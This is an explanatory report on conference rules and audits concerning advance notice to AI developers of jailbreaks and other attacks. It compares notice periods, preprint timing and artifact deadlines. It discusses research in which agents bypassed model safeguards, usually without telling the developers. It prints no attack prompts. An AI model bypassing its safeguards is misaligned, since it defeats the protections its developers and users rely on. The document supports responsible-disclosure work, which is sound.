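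Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, but only in what the handbook calls extreme cases. NeurIPS says in its call for ethics reviewers that rejection is for gross violations in rare situations, and that authors in past cases received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. Neither text gives the number of flagged or rejected papers. Outsiders would struggle to count them from the conference website because NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and authors decide whether to release the ethics reviews of accepted papers.

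Besides leading to formal rejection, an ethical problem can also lower a paper's ordinary review score. NeurIPS reviewers score papers from 1 to 6. The two highest scores are reserved for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and unaddressed ethical considerations are listed as an example of what merits a 1. A reviewer who thinks the developer should have been warned can therefore mark the paper down without flagging it, and the rejection would look like any other. These rules don't show how many reviewers do this. The handbook also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms, so an author who admits to not having notified anyone yet should in principle fare better than one who leaves it out.

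### ICML and ICLR

ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS Code but left out the sentence on disclosure. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods and discuss them thoughtfully. The organisers strongly encourage them to propose mitigations. Authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of a general method, but a working jailbreak for a named product is hardly speculative. Its authors would have to discuss the risk, though the rules would not require them to tell the company.

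Reviewers at ICML choose from a list of categories when they flag a paper. The closest to an unreported attack is "Privacy and Security", but the organisers illustrate it with datasets that contain personal information. Another category, legal compliance, includes terms of use, so a reviewer could more easily flag the student for breaking a chatbot's terms while testing it than for failing to tell the company what she found. ICML refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion of the categories, and the Code does contain the missing sentence. But this reference is a weak basis for a duty, since ICML left the sentence out when it adapted the Code.

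ICLR has an older and broader rule in its Code of Ethics, last reviewed in August 2020. Under it, researchers should disclose a system's limitations and possible problems to "the appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy the system. For a jailbreak, this would mean telling the company that runs the chatbot, and perhaps the businesses that have built products on it. But the wording fits researchers describing their own system at least as well, and it gives no timetable.

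Elsewhere in the Code, ICLR refers to an "additional obligation" to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. The reporting instructions are in a closing section, which covers complaints about research contributions and conduct at the conference but does not explain how to contact a developer. ICLR describes the Code as a set of principles, not as prescriptive, although it reserves the right to reject work that violates it.

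ICLR 2027 requires authors to read and follow the Code and to acknowledge it when they submit. In its author guidelines, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to a page for papers that raise concerns, and mentions "potentially harmful insights" and security issues as suitable topics. This statement is optional, although authors must include one about their use of AI tools. An author could therefore submit a jailbreak without mentioning disclosure, and a reviewer who objected would have to rely on the Code's general language, which dates from 2020.

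### From impact statements to checklists

The written statements that machine learning conferences now request date back to 2020, when NeurIPS asked authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. ICML still requires a separate impact statement, and its 2026 call for papers refers authors to a post with advice written for NeurIPS 2020. NeurIPS no longer requires a section on broader impacts. Its authors instead complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and can discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper.

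ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for ACL's language processing conferences, introduced a checklist in December 2021. It says the checklist drew largely on the NeurIPS checklist of that year. In *Arr Changes December* (2021), the organisers said its purpose was to "inform and educate". In 2022, ICML told authors in its *Publication Ethics* to follow the NeurIPS Ethics Guidelines, and it later produced its own adaptation of them.

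How much authors have to write varies. For papers whose consequences are those familiar from machine learning in general, ICML provides a statement that authors may copy word for word. It says, in effect, that the work has many potential consequences but none that needs highlighting. That is probably enough for a proof about optimisation, but it would be a poor choice for a jailbreak, and ICML warns authors that their use of the statement will be apparent if somebody later flags the paper.

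A checklist makes it harder for authors to skip a subject altogether, but a ticked box is weak evidence of what they did. The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, which encourages honest answers but makes the checklist a poor means of enforcement. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the ACL conferences publish completed checklists with accepted papers from EMNLP 2025 onwards, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Publication lets readers with inside knowledge, including a developer's staff, notice a wrong answer.

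Impact statements and checklists ask authors to reflect on consequences, which they can do without contacting anyone. A student could fully satisfy the request by writing two careful pages on how criminals might use her jailbreak, even if the model's developer learns about the attack on the same day as everyone else.

### Thirty days at the ACL conferences

The ACL rule took effect on 25 April 2025 and covers work that describes new ways of making a model or other technology behave in an unintended and potentially harmful way. ACL venues, which include the main and regional conferences, workshops and two journals, allow such work only as part of coordinated disclosure (Cahill et al.). Authors must try to contact the developers and wait at least 30 days after notifying them before first publishing the work, even as a preprint. The 30 days may run while the paper is under review.

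Authors must document whom they contacted, how and on which dates, and the date of any reply. The rule does not require a reply, so a developer cannot block a paper by not answering. The student who wrote to a company two weeks ago and has heard nothing would need to wait another 16 days before posting, but she would not have to negotiate a date or wait for a repair. The record does not prove that she contacted the company, because the policy does not ask for copies of the messages, but the developer can contradict an author who invents a date.

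The ACL counts preprints as publication, while the IEEE S&P policy refers only to "publication" and does not specify whether preprints count. Under the ACL rule, someone who posts a jailbreak without warning the developer cannot fix the omission later, because the preprint was the first publication. On a strict reading, a paper that was posted without notice and then rejected by NeurIPS would be barred from every ACL venue, unless it was posted before the rule took effect. However, papers without a record of disclosure only "may be" in breach, so editors could presumably make allowances for an author who had never thought of submitting to an ACL conference when the preprint went up.

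The rule covers only attacks that use a specific, previously unpublished adversarial technique to cause harm. Dangerous advice that a chatbot gives in response to an ordinary question is not a vulnerability in the ACL's sense, so there is no duty to wait. Authors who try an already published jailbreak on a new model have no such duty either, even though the model's developer may not know that it works. The rule therefore excludes the many papers that measure ordinary failures, and the duty depends on the novelty of the technique and only loosely on the danger to users.

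Thirty days is less than the 45 to 90 that IEEE S&P recommended in its 2025 text, and a company that needs to retrain its model will often want longer. The policy describes the wait as "reasonable but limited", and 30 days is a minimum, so authors can offer more. Another ACL rule makes it harder to release work in stages, because authors who promise code or data must make them available by publication. They could still withhold working prompts from a preprint, as in the agentic commerce case, but would have to release any promised material before the paper appeared in the proceedings.

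Individual venues can be stricter. AACL 2025 SRW's *Author Guidelines*, written for a student research workshop at the ACL's Asia-Pacific conference, name jailbreaks specifically. Authors had to contact the developers before submission and describe the process in the paper's ethical considerations section. The general policy would have let them contact the developer after submission, as long as nothing became public for 30 days.

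Leon Derczynski, who helped write the policy, also co-wrote *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the ethics of security research in language processing. Lent and colleagues warn that accidental oversights in this young field can cause tangible harm, such as breaches of privacy or the spread of malicious models. On that view, many researchers who fail to notify developers would simply not know the custom, and a written rule with a number in it should help them more than a general appeal to responsibility.

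Enforcement depends on reviewers noticing the problem. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a huge majority of flagged papers came with no justification. They also told reviewers not to request an ethics review merely because a paper lacked an ethics section, which was not mandatory. That advice predates the disclosure rule. A reviewer who follows it too readily might treat a missing disclosure record like a missing ethics section and not flag it, even though the missing record may now be a breach in itself.

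The ACL Ethics Committee advises conferences to confine ethics chairs to how the research was done, leaving aside future uses that the authors do not discuss. This division of labour probably helps with advance notice, because warning the developer is part of how the authors conducted the research, and a reviewer can check the dates without predicting who might misuse the attack. Ordinary reviewers and area chairs can also reject a paper on ethical grounds, and the committee stresses in its *ethical review recommendations* that its existence should not discourage them from doing so.

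Problems found late are still hard to handle. For the 2025 main conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* scheduled the screening of flagged papers for April and required all ethics reviews to finish before final decisions in early May. Authors who first wrote to a developer in response to such a review could not have given 30 days' notice before those decisions. They might have done so before the paper appeared if they had kept it offline. For problems that emerge after publication, Cahill and colleagues provide for public corrections and, in rare cases, retraction.

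### One jailbreak paper at two conferences

Suppose the student's jailbreak works on chatbots from two companies. The first company has a disclosure procedure that covers model behaviour and asks researchers to wait 90 days before publishing. The second has only a general contact address. She is considering submitting to NeurIPS 2026 and USENIX Security 2026.

USENIX would have expected her to write to both companies as soon as she discovered the attack, but NeurIPS doesn't ask her to do anything at that point. Under the NeurIPS Code, she should follow the first company's procedure, so she has to report the attack to that company and delay publication for 90 days. The second company has no procedure for her to follow, so she must decide for herself whether sending it a message counts as one of the Code's "concrete steps".

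USENIX would require its ethics appendix at submission and expect her to state whom she had told and what happened as a result. If she had told nobody, the conference might reject the paper unless she could justify the delay. At NeurIPS, she would complete the checklist and consider possible harms. She could include a paragraph on disclosure, but it would count towards the nine-page limit for the main text, and no rule would require her to name the companies she had contacted.

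She might also want to post a preprint that day. Both conferences allow this, and NeurIPS says its rules are meant to give authors the date stamp. But if she reported the attack to the first company only a week earlier, posting the full jailbreak would violate that company's procedure and therefore the NeurIPS Code. The same preprint would break no explicit USENIX rule on timing, since both companies knew about the attack before she submitted.

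Either conference might flag the paper during review. At USENIX, the research ethics committee could question her and then advise the chairs. At NeurIPS, an ethics reviewer would probably read the paper between 6 and 20 July and might suggest that she contact the second company. She could do so the same day and say so in her reply. The programme chairs say they rarely reject papers on ethical grounds, so they probably wouldn't reject hers, but an unconvinced reviewer could still lower its score.

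If she waits a year and submits to USENIX Security 2027 instead, the call itself will no longer include an instruction to notify anyone on discovery. NeurIPS would then be stricter for the first company's chatbot, because of that company's 90 days. Neither conference would set a date for the second company's chatbot.

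## Conference dates, preprints and notice periods compared

An author can usually give a developer 90 days' notice, the upper end of the range that IEEE S&P recommends, if the conference reviews submissions confidentially and the author publishes nothing until the proceedings come out. Giving that much notice is harder when the author wants to post a preprint early or the conference makes submissions public before deciding on them.

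### Three calendars

The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium took submissions in two cycles. For the second, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) gave deadlines of 29 January for registering a paper and 5 February for submitting it. Decisions were due on 14 May, and accepted papers were to go online on 12 August, the first day of the symposium. The programme committee has to treat submissions as confidential.

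NeurIPS also reviews in confidence. Its 2026 submission deadline was set for 6 May and decisions for 24 September, with meetings in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris between 6 and 13 December. Its handbook doesn't say when accepted papers go online, but final versions for its datasets and benchmarks track are due on 6 November, so some papers could well appear before the meetings. Rejected papers stay private unless their authors ask, within two weeks of the decision, to make them public.

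ICLR hosts submissions and reviews on the website OpenReview, where anyone can read them while reviewing is still going on. In its author guide for 2026, ICLR set the paper deadline for 24 September 2025, promised public reviews by 11 November and planned decisions for 22 January 2026. The guide gives no date for when submissions become visible. The best evidence is *ICLR 26*, a copy of OpenReview's records, in which submissions are marked as readable by everyone and share a time stamp from the early hours of 8 October 2025. The stamp appears to record when the submissions opened, though ICLR has not confirmed this. They must have been visible by 11 November, when the public discussion began. The conference took place from 23 to 27 April 2026, according to AIScholar's *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*.

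| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2026 | USENIX Security 2026, second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper deadline | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| Conference first shows the paper to the public | After acceptance; no date given | Apparently 8 October 2025; 11 November at the latest | 12 August 2026 |
| Decision | 24 September 2026 | Planned for 22 January 2026 | 14 May 2026 |
| Conference | 6–13 December 2026 | 23–27 April 2026 | 12–14 August 2026 |

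### Counting the days

If the student wrote to the developer on 29 January 2026, the day she registered her paper with USENIX, 90 days' notice would end on 29 April, 15 weeks before the symposium. If she wrote on 5 February, when she submitted the paper, the notice would end on 6 May, a week before she learned whether USENIX had accepted it. Waiting for the decision on 14 May would still leave exactly 90 days before the symposium on 12 August, but it would go against the USENIX guidelines, which expect notice on discovery.

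The next table shows the same calculation for all three conferences when the author posts no preprint. The dates used are 8 October for ICLR and 6 December for NeurIPS. If NeurIPS puts papers online in November, its figures are a few weeks lower.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2026 | USENIX Security 2026, second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice if the author writes on the paper deadline | 214 days | 14 days | 188 days |
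| Notice if the author writes on the decision date | 73 days | None | 90 days |
| Last day to write for 45 days' notice | 22 October 2026 | 24 August 2025 | 28 June 2026 |
| Last day to write for 90 days' notice | 7 September 2026 | 10 July 2025 | 14 May 2026 |

At ICLR, an author who wanted to give 90 days' notice had to write to the developer eleven weeks before the deadline, and many attack papers don't exist in any form that early. An author who wrote on the day of submission gave two weeks' notice, or 48 days if the true opening date was 11 November. Because 48 days is just inside the IEEE S&P range, the uncertainty about the date matters a good deal in judging whether ICLR authors gave reasonable notice.

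ICLR's call for papers gives 25 September 2026 as the paper deadline for the 2027 conference, but its author guidelines give 16 September, so authors should also check which date they are counting from. If the call for papers is right and ICLR again makes submissions public two weeks after the deadline, papers submitted for 2027 will be public from about 9 October.

The first USENIX cycle left less time for notice than the second. USENIX notified authors of its decisions on 4 December 2025, required final versions by 15 January 2026, and planned to publish the papers after that. An author who waited for acceptance before writing to the developer could count on giving only 42 days' notice.

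### Notice while the author is writing

Researchers can notify a developer before they finish the paper. The developer can then work on a repair while the researchers run more experiments, write up the results and wait for reviews. If the notice period is *N* days and the researchers notify the developer *T* days before they would have published anyway, giving notice delays publication by *N* − *T* days, or not at all if *T* is at least *N*.

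Suppose the student found her jailbreak on 1 December 2025 and wrote to the developer the same day. She submitted to USENIX on 5 February, 66 days later, and wanted to post a preprint that evening. A 90-day notice period would have delayed the preprint by 24 days, to 1 March. A 45-day period would have caused no delay, since it would have ended on 15 January. If she had first written to the developer on 5 February, a 90-day period would have delayed the preprint to 6 May. If she was content to publish with the proceedings in August, none of these periods would have delayed her.

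When the student in the opening example submits her paper next week, about 21 days will have passed since she wrote to the developer. She would then have to wait another 69 days to post a preprint under a 90-day notice period, or 24 days under a 45-day one. Notice periods delay fast projects the most, because little of the wait overlaps with writing time.

The periods also overlap less neatly when an attack turns out to work on more systems. If the student discovered on 20 January that the same prompt worked on a second company's chatbot, that company's 90 days would run until 20 April, even though she had told the first company in December. She could publish in March without naming the second company, but readers would presumably try the prompt on other chatbots within hours, so in practice the publication date depends on when the last developer is told.

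Early notice can also disrupt the experiments, because a developer that runs its model as an online service may block the attack mid-project. The student might then be unable to run extra tests that a reviewer asks for. Dated records of the prompts, answers and model version would help, but they wouldn't let her test anything new.

The notice period keeps running after a paper is rejected. USENIX sent its early rejections on 17 March 2026, and an author who received one could revise the paper for the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May. If she had told the developer about the attack on the day she first submitted to USENIX, her 90 days would also have ended on 6 May, and she could have posted a preprint alongside the NeurIPS submission.

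### Preprints during review

ICLR, USENIX and NeurIPS all allow preprints during anonymous review. ICLR accepts a nearly identical version on arXiv, as long as the submission does not point to it as the authors' own. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to search for preprints and asks authors to leave "Under review at NeurIPS" off the public version. It may treat aggressive advertising of a submission as a breach of its anonymity rules. USENIX warns authors against timing an announcement so that reviewers learn who wrote the paper.

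A preprint posted on the day the developer hears about the attack gives no advance notice, however long the review takes. Conference schedules allow time for notice, but authors often give it up by posting a preprint sooner to get an early date stamp.

An author who told the developer about her attack on 5 February could post a preprint on 6 May instead of in February. The developer would have had the full 90 days, and the work would still be public 14 weeks before the USENIX proceedings in August. A reviewer might find the timing suspicious, since 6 May fell between the authors' replies to reviews in April and the decision on 14 May. But if she had given the developer the date in February, she could show that it had nothing to do with the review.

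A NeurIPS rule makes it somewhat safer for researchers to delay publication briefly. For 2026, reviewers would generally not reject a submission because of work that appeared online after 1 March. An author who reported an attack to the developer on 1 March and kept her paper offline until the submission deadline would have given 66 days' notice. A rival preprint posted during that time would not normally have led reviewers to reject her paper, though its authors could still have claimed to be first.

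Posting a preprint is hard to undo. ICLR tells authors that they cannot delete or modify a submission, and compares this rule with arXiv's. On arXiv, authors can add a corrected version or mark a paper as withdrawn, but earlier versions remain available. Suppose the student posts the full jailbreak, and the developer replies three days later that a repair is a week away. She can upload a new version without the prompts, but anyone can still open the old one. A first version that leaves out the working prompts is therefore safer when a developer has not yet replied.

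### Public submissions at ICLR

Once the deadline has passed, an ICLR author has little control over when the attack becomes public. OpenReview deletes a paper withdrawn before the deadline, but moves one withdrawn later to a public list and immediately shows the author's name. So if she learns in the first week of October that the developer needs another month, withdrawing the paper would not keep the attack private and would reveal her name.

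She also cannot edit it in time. For 2026, ICLR allowed no changes between the deadline and the release of the reviews, so if submissions opened on 8 October, they were public for about five weeks exactly as uploaded. Authors could revise their papers from 11 November to 3 December, but OpenReview keeps links to the original submission.

Under ICLR's rules, rejected and withdrawn papers stay public with their authors' names. Of the 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, ICLR accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew 5,042. Authors can keep an attack paper private after NeurIPS rejects it, to give a developer more time, but by the time ICLR rejects a paper, it has already been public for months.

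ICLR authors can show reviewers part of an attack without making that part public. The ICLR guidelines offer three ways to share code. Uploading a file with the paper or putting a link in the text makes the code public. The third way is to wait until the discussion forums open and then post a link in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can read. A jailbreak author could describe the method in general terms in the paper and share the working prompts in such a comment. She would have to plan this before the deadline, and some reviewers would probably complain that they couldn't assess the paper from its text.

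A public submission on OpenReview reveals as much as a preprint does, so it is reasonable to treat the day submissions become public as ICLR's publication date when giving developers notice. An author who tells a developer that the paper "will be presented in April" has given a misleading date if anyone can read it in October.

### Artifact deadlines

USENIX keeps the paper confidential until the symposium, but from 2026 authors must make their code, data and other artifacts available to reviewers at submission, through anonymized links. A link that appears only in a confidential paper is hard for outsiders to find, but the repository itself may be publicly accessible.

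The artifact deadline, which comes after acceptance, is more serious. According to the call for artifacts, USENIX required authors in the second cycle to submit their artifacts for an availability check by 21 May 2026, or by 28 May if the reviewers had asked for final changes. A committee then verified that the artifacts were public and permanently stored, and gave its decision on 9 June. Working attack code could therefore be public 83 days before the paper that describes it. An author who told the developer on 5 February would have given 105 days' notice by 21 May, but one who waited for the acceptance on 14 May would have given only a week, even though the symposium was 90 days away.

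USENIX lets authors withhold artifacts. One reason it accepts is that releasing an attack method would let people use it before defences are in place, and it lists exploits for unrepaired flaws as an example of material that may raise ethical concerns. But authors must justify withholding artifacts in the paper when they submit it. If the reviewers are not persuaded, the authors must release the artifacts or USENIX will not publish the paper. An author who submits everything in February and develops doubts in May would struggle to withhold the artifacts then, because USENIX accepts papers on condition that artifacts provided at submission remain available.

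USENIX recommends restricted access for sensitive material, as an option between full release and none. Zenodo, a public archive for research data, lets authors deposit files permanently and approve each request to see them. The student could put her test scripts and results in an open deposit and her working prompts in a restricted one. Authors may not restrict access to material that isn't sensitive, and their paper can lose its acceptance if they do. The committee that checks artifacts also agrees to keep what it sees confidential, including exploits under embargo, so the student could have her results verified without publishing the prompts.

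The argument based on missing defences applies better to a flaw with an expected repair date than to a jailbreak. Under the USENIX texts, reviewers decide whether a partial filter counts as a defence.

NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, and it "strongly encourages" a public release with the accepted paper. Authors there have much less to explain if they withhold the prompts until the notice period ends.

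### Delaying an accepted paper

Of the three, only USENIX has rules that allow an embargo on an accepted paper. It would have published first-cycle papers after the January deadline for final versions, but authors could ask it to hold them until 12 August, almost seven months later. They had to ask by 12 February. The student might have needed an embargo if she had learned of the acceptance in December while the developer was still retraining its model.

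The embargo cannot run past the opening of the symposium. USENIX also took embargo requests from second-cycle authors until 9 July, but their papers were already due to appear on 12 August, so an embargo gave them no extra time. Authors also could not easily withdraw if a developer asked for more time, because USENIX does not allow withdrawals once the period for replying to reviews has begun, which in the second cycle was 16 April. At NeurIPS, authors can withdraw at any point in the reviewing process and the paper stays private, but they then have to start again at another conference.

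### Leaks

Confidential review depends on the security of the website that holds the papers. USENIX Security and ACM CCS both use a site called HotCRP. On 16 January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP to download the PDFs and attachments of about 500 submissions to CCS 2026, according to *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026), which the site published the same day. The flaw let any author download other authors' documents, but not choose which paper they came from. The attacker could not see who had written the papers. HotCRP had contained the flaw since October 2025, but an initial investigation found no bulk downloads from other conferences.

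ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS 2026* (2025), the conference's news page, includes a statement from the programme chairs about a breach that happened before the submission deadline. The affected authors heard about it on 16 January. The chairs kept a time-stamped copy of the downloaded material and invited authors to contact them if they thought someone had stolen their ideas.

Neither account says whether the downloads included embargoed findings. It would be surprising if none of 500 submissions to a security conference described an unrepaired flaw, but that is a guess based on the conference's subject. The chairs' offer deals with credit and does nothing for users of a product whose unrepaired flaw was in one of the PDFs. Neither statement mentions advising authors to warn developers. An author whose leaked paper described such a flaw would have good reason to contact the developer the same day,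 and to shorten the notice period if the attack began to circulate. Because the papers leaked before the deadline, authors who had planned to notify the developer then would not yet have done so.

Kohler's notice also includes an example of how quickly developers can fix ordinary software once they are told of a flaw. On the day of the breach, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL reported a separate, more dangerous flaw that could have let an attacker run code on the server. The announcement of that flaw, dated the same day, already included a fix. Organisations that ran their own copies of HotCRP still had to install the update.

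Two months earlier, a bug in OpenReview had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 ICLR 2026 papers, about 45% of the conference. ICLR learned of the bug on 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but some people had reportedly known of it since 11 November. The papers were already public, so the leak did not reveal any attacks, but it ended the anonymity of people who had published them. An author who had written to a developer under a pseudonym, or had not contacted it at all, could no longer count on staying anonymous to the company until January.

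## Counts of how many papers report notifying anyone

Conference calendars often leave time for a notice period, and three recent audits of papers have examined how many authors use it. The audits suggest that most authors who find ordinary security flaws report telling those responsible, but provide much less evidence about attacks on AI models.

### Every 2024 paper at four conferences

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics and, separately, whether it mentioned responsible disclosure or vulnerability disclosure. Of these papers, 257 (22%) mentioned disclosure and 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics.

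Three researchers coded the first 30 papers together. Two of them then worked independently in batches of 30, and the team met after each batch to settle questions. After 460 papers, only one person coded each paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. The coders skimmed each paper and, if they found nothing about ethics, searched it for words such as "disclosure", "notify" and "responsible". They may have missed a few papers that used none of their search terms, for example by writing "we contacted the company in March".

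The results differed between conferences. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Conference, 2024 | Papers | Mention disclosure | Discuss ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 118 (28%) | 143 (34%) |
| NDSS | 140 | 33 (24%) | 29 (21%) |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 54 (20%) | 75 (28%) |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 52 (16%) | 68 (21%) |
| All four | 1,154 | 257 (22%) | 315 (27%) |

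At NDSS, more papers mentioned disclosure than discussed ethics, so at least four NDSS papers mentioned disclosure but still counted among the 839 with no ethics discussion. Some authors evidently report a notice as a technical fact, perhaps in the section that describes the flaw, without discussing ethics. The 839 therefore can't be treated as papers whose authors told nobody.

The gap between USENIX Security and ACM CCS is too large to be due to chance. ACM CCS was the only one of the four whose 2024 call for papers did not mention disclosure, so its authors may have had less reason to write about it. But it may instead have published more papers with no flaw to report, and the counts are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

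The same problem affects the overall figure of 22%. Most of the 839 papers made theoretical contributions, proposed better designs or presented methods for finding flaws, and did not report any particular flaw, so their authors had nobody to notify. To calculate how often authors gave notice when they had something to report, one would need the number of papers that describe a flaw in someone's product. The researchers had codes for papers that discuss a vulnerability and for those that do so without reporting disclosure, but their appendix tables give no totals for either. They also chose not to publish all their paper-by-paper data, so that nobody could use it to shame colleagues, and outsiders therefore cannot work out the missing share.

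Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about a fifth. Researchers who study people often need approval from an institutional review board before they start, and 99 of the 116 papers mentioned such approval. Research on attacks usually has no equivalent step. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that review boards may decline to consider vulnerability disclosures, either because no human subjects are involved or because the board lacks the expertise. A conference reviewer may therefore be the first person to ask whether the developer knows about the attack.

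### Security papers compared with privacy papers

Koch and colleagues avoided papers with nothing to report by selecting ones likely to have found something. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published since 2018 at the ten conferences whose calls for papers they had read. A security paper had to contain "vulnerability" and some form of "detect". A privacy paper had to name either the European privacy law, GDPR, or the Californian one, CCPA, and contain some form of "violate". They then read the abstracts and removed papers that were purely theoretical or only proposed defences.

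The security search produced far more matches than the privacy search, so the researchers took a sample. For each year, they grouped the conferences by what their calls said about disclosure and drew one paper at random from each group. In 2022, for example, one group had two conferences and another had five, and each contributed one paper. The sample covers different kinds of policy, but a paper in a small group was more likely to be chosen than one in a large group, so the sample's percentages do not describe the ten conferences as a whole.

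Of the 23 security papers, 16 (70%) reported telling all responsible parties, one reported telling some of them, and six did not report telling anyone. Two of those six discussed disclosure and explained the decision against it, and the other four did not mention it. Of the 19 privacy papers, four reported telling all responsible parties, three reported telling some, and 12 did not report telling anyone.

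Even if the security papers had been a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 23 would be about 49% to 84%. For the privacy papers, it would be about 9% to 43%. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two fields is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If the share of authors who gave notice was also 70% in 2024, the 257 papers in the larger audit that mentioned disclosure would imply about 370 with a flaw to report, or roughly a third of the total. This estimate is rough because the two audits define disclosure differently and cover different years.

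Judging by their titles, none of the 23 security papers attacks a machine learning model. A few use machine learning to look for flaws in ordinary software, and others deal with web browsers, USB devices, blockchains and wireless charging. The 70% figure comes from a field where most authors knew the custom and could name a maker able to repair the fault, so it would be risky to assume the same figure for people who publish jailbreaks.

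The privacy papers may be a better guide to what happens when researchers bring different habits to a security conference. Only one of the five privacy papers in the sample from USENIX Security reported disclosure, although many security authors there did so routinely. Apparently, not everyone who publishes at a conference adopts its disclosure norms. A machine learning researcher who sends a jailbreak paper to USENIX for the first time might likewise follow the habits of her own field.

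But the comparison has limits. Koch and colleagues required papers to name a privacy law, so they found many studies of legal compliance, such as whether websites respect a visitor's choice about cookies. They argue that breaking such a law does not always harm anyone, which weakens the case for advance notice. An attack that makes a chatbot reveal personal information from its training data is different because others could use it against the people whose data it exposes. By Koch and colleagues' reasoning, a paper on such an attack belongs with the security papers, even if its authors consider it privacy research.

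### Agents that bypass a model's safeguards

Happe and Cito came closest to counting notices to AI developers, in their audit of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that hack. Some of these agents need a person to approve their commands.

On 8 June 2026, the two researchers searched Scopus, an index of published research, and found 215 candidates, 35 of which were suitable. They then looked through the works that cited the two earliest and most cited of these 35 papers. This gave them another 186 candidates, 19 of which were suitable and absent from the Scopus results. Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, they had two language models code the papers from the same instructions, then reviewed every disagreement themselves.

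Nine of the 54 papers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards and did not report telling its developer. Another three used a model chosen because its safeguards were weaker. The remaining 42 did not use a bypass. No paper fell into the fourth category, which was bypassing the safeguards and telling the developer.

Authors in this field did contact companies about other things. In three papers, researchers reported telling model developers about dangerous abilities they had observed, although they did not report a bypass. One paper, on consumer robots, described new flaws of the traditional kind, and its authors told the companies responsible. Researchers seem to have given notice of what they considered findings, and to have treated the bypass as part of the set-up. Happe and Cito similarly describe bypasses as a normalised "byproduct" of the work. They started their citation search from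 two papers, both among the nine, and wrote one of the two themselves. The omission was evidently common practice in the field and not limited to careless authors.

According to their paper-by-paper table, six of the nine papers came with public code or printed the attack prompts. The developers could have read these, but publishing them gave no advance notice.

Nine is a small sample. Even if a quarter of authors in this position normally told the developer, there would be about a one in thirteen chance that none in a group of nine had done so. The result is good evidence that notice was uncommon, but not that it never happened. It also doesn't cover papers whose main result is a new jailbreak. Researchers who write those papers can hardly overlook the bypass and have more reason to wonder whether the developer should know, but they may also worry more about a rival publishing first.

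In 31 of the papers in the same audit, the authors acknowledged that people could misuse their agent. Only seven of those papers included a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito's definition of a countermeasure included telling a company about a flaw or bypass, restricting access to the code, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. A paragraph about misuse is therefore weak evidence that the authors told anyone.

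### Preprints and peer-reviewed papers

The comparison by Happe and Cito does not suggest that preprints cover ethics and notice less than peer-reviewed papers do, even though preprints can appear without any review. Their 35 papers from Scopus were peer-reviewed, and they describe the 19 they found through citations as preprints. The preprints were roughly one and a half times as likely to include an ethics statement, discuss both benefits and harms, or mention possible misuse. The only paper that mentioned any kind of ethics screening was a preprint, as were all the papers whose authors restricted access to their code for security reasons.

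The share of papers with a bypass was nearly the same for peer-reviewed papers and preprints. Happe and Cito give 23% for the peer-reviewed papers and 21% for the preprints, but these figures include three papers whose authors chose a model with weaker safeguards. Without those three, the table shows six of the 35 peer-reviewed papers and three of the 19 preprints, or about one in six in each group. None of the six peer-reviewed papers reports a notice in its published version.

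Four of the 19 preprints reported contacting a company about a dangerous ability or a traditional flaw, compared with none of the 35 other papers. This difference is weak evidence because it comes from combining two kinds of contact after seeing the results. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant on the measures the researchers chose in advance. The results suggest that these preprints were no worse, but they don't show that preprints are better in general.

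Some of the difference may come from the kinds of papers in each group. At least five of the peer-reviewed papers were no more than five pages long, which leaves little space to discuss ethics. The citation search may also have favoured authors who knew the field's earlier work and its customs. The preprint authors were less cautious in one respect, though, as they released code or attack prompts in 68% of their papers, compared with 40% for the peer-reviewed group.

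Reviewers can ask for a disclosure statement, but authors can also write one without being asked. It therefore makes more sense to check a preprint on an attack for a statement than to assume it has none because it hasn't been peer reviewed.

### A 2022 review of attacks on machine learning

An earlier review, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), covered relevant papers but did not check whether they reported notifying anyone. It started with more than 1,500 papers from the 2019 to 2021 proceedings of the four leading security conferences, narrowed them to 131 candidates, and kept 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks. Nearly three quarters of the 88 were mainly about attacks.

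Two of the researchers independently read each paper and answered 12 questions about it, for example what type of attack it covered, whether the authors considered costs, whether they had released their code, and what the imagined attacker knew. None of the questions was about notifying a developer of an attack. The researchers do call for more "source-code disclosure", by which they mean publishing the code behind a paper.

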